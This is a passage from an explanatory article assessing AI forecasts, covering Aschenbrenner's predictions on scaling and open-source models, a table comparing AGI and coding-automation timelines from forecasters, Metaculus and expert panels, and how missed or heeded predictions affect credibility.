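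Scaling is less certain than that verdict suggests. In February, AI Futures Project guessed, with extremely wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, which was released a year earlier. If so, recent gains came more from better methods than from the ever larger runs that Aschenbrenner had emphasised.

Aschenbrenner's clear failure was his prediction that open-source models would fade. The scorecard's author put DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open models, about three to six months behind the best models. This error matters more than the revenue figure, because Aschenbrenner's case for racing relied on a lead long enough to leave time for safety work, and three to six months leaves little. Some readers replied that Chinese companies kept up largely by training on the output of American models. If so, they would find it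 hard to overtake, but the lead would still be short.

It is too early to judge his forecasts of AGI and of a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. By AGI he meant an automated AI researcher. If OpenAI meets its target of building one by March 2028, his AGI forecast will have been off by three months, and it would be unreasonable to call it a false alarm.

### Where forecasts stood in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed its expert panel and a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) in April and May 2026. It asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, meaning AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The table compares their answers with those of Metaculus users and the *AI 2027* team.

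| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Lifland's revised model | June 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2029 or 2030, by method |
| Kokotajlo | February 2026 | Full coding automation | 2029 |
| Lifland | February 2026 | Full coding automation | Early 2030s |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
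| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

The gap of nearly 20 years between Metaculus and the panel comes partly from the institute's demanding definition and partly from real disagreement. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so the panel's later dates aren't a neutral standard for judging the earlier ones.

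Sceptics also make dated predictions that could prove wrong. In April 2025 a forum user predicted that on 1 January 2030 AGI would neither exist nor be imminent, and asked whether believers would then move their dates back another five years. The question is fair, and the prediction may be right. But the first evidence the user gave was that leading models scored close to zero on a set of puzzles that people find easy, and scores on a later version of that test, ARC-AGI-3, rose steeply in 2026.

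Safety advocates could lose credibility because of AI companies' missed predictions. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research expected the prediction to be "clearly falsified by the middle of 2027". It was unclear how confident Anthropic was, since phrases such as "we expect" suggested more than 50% and other statements seemed weaker. People who hear companies and their critics name the same year are unlikely to keep track of which of them was wrong.

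A predicted date can also pass without the event because people heeded the warning. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that could not handle the new date. Little went wrong, and many people decided that the alarm had been unwarranted. The *AI 2027* team's forecasts of August 2026 were conditional on companies "going as fast as is technically feasible". If pauses like OpenAI's grow long enough to delay AGI by two years, the forecasts won't have been wrong, but anyone who remembers only the year will think they were. Forecasters could guard against this by also publishing now the date they would expect if the companies slowed down.
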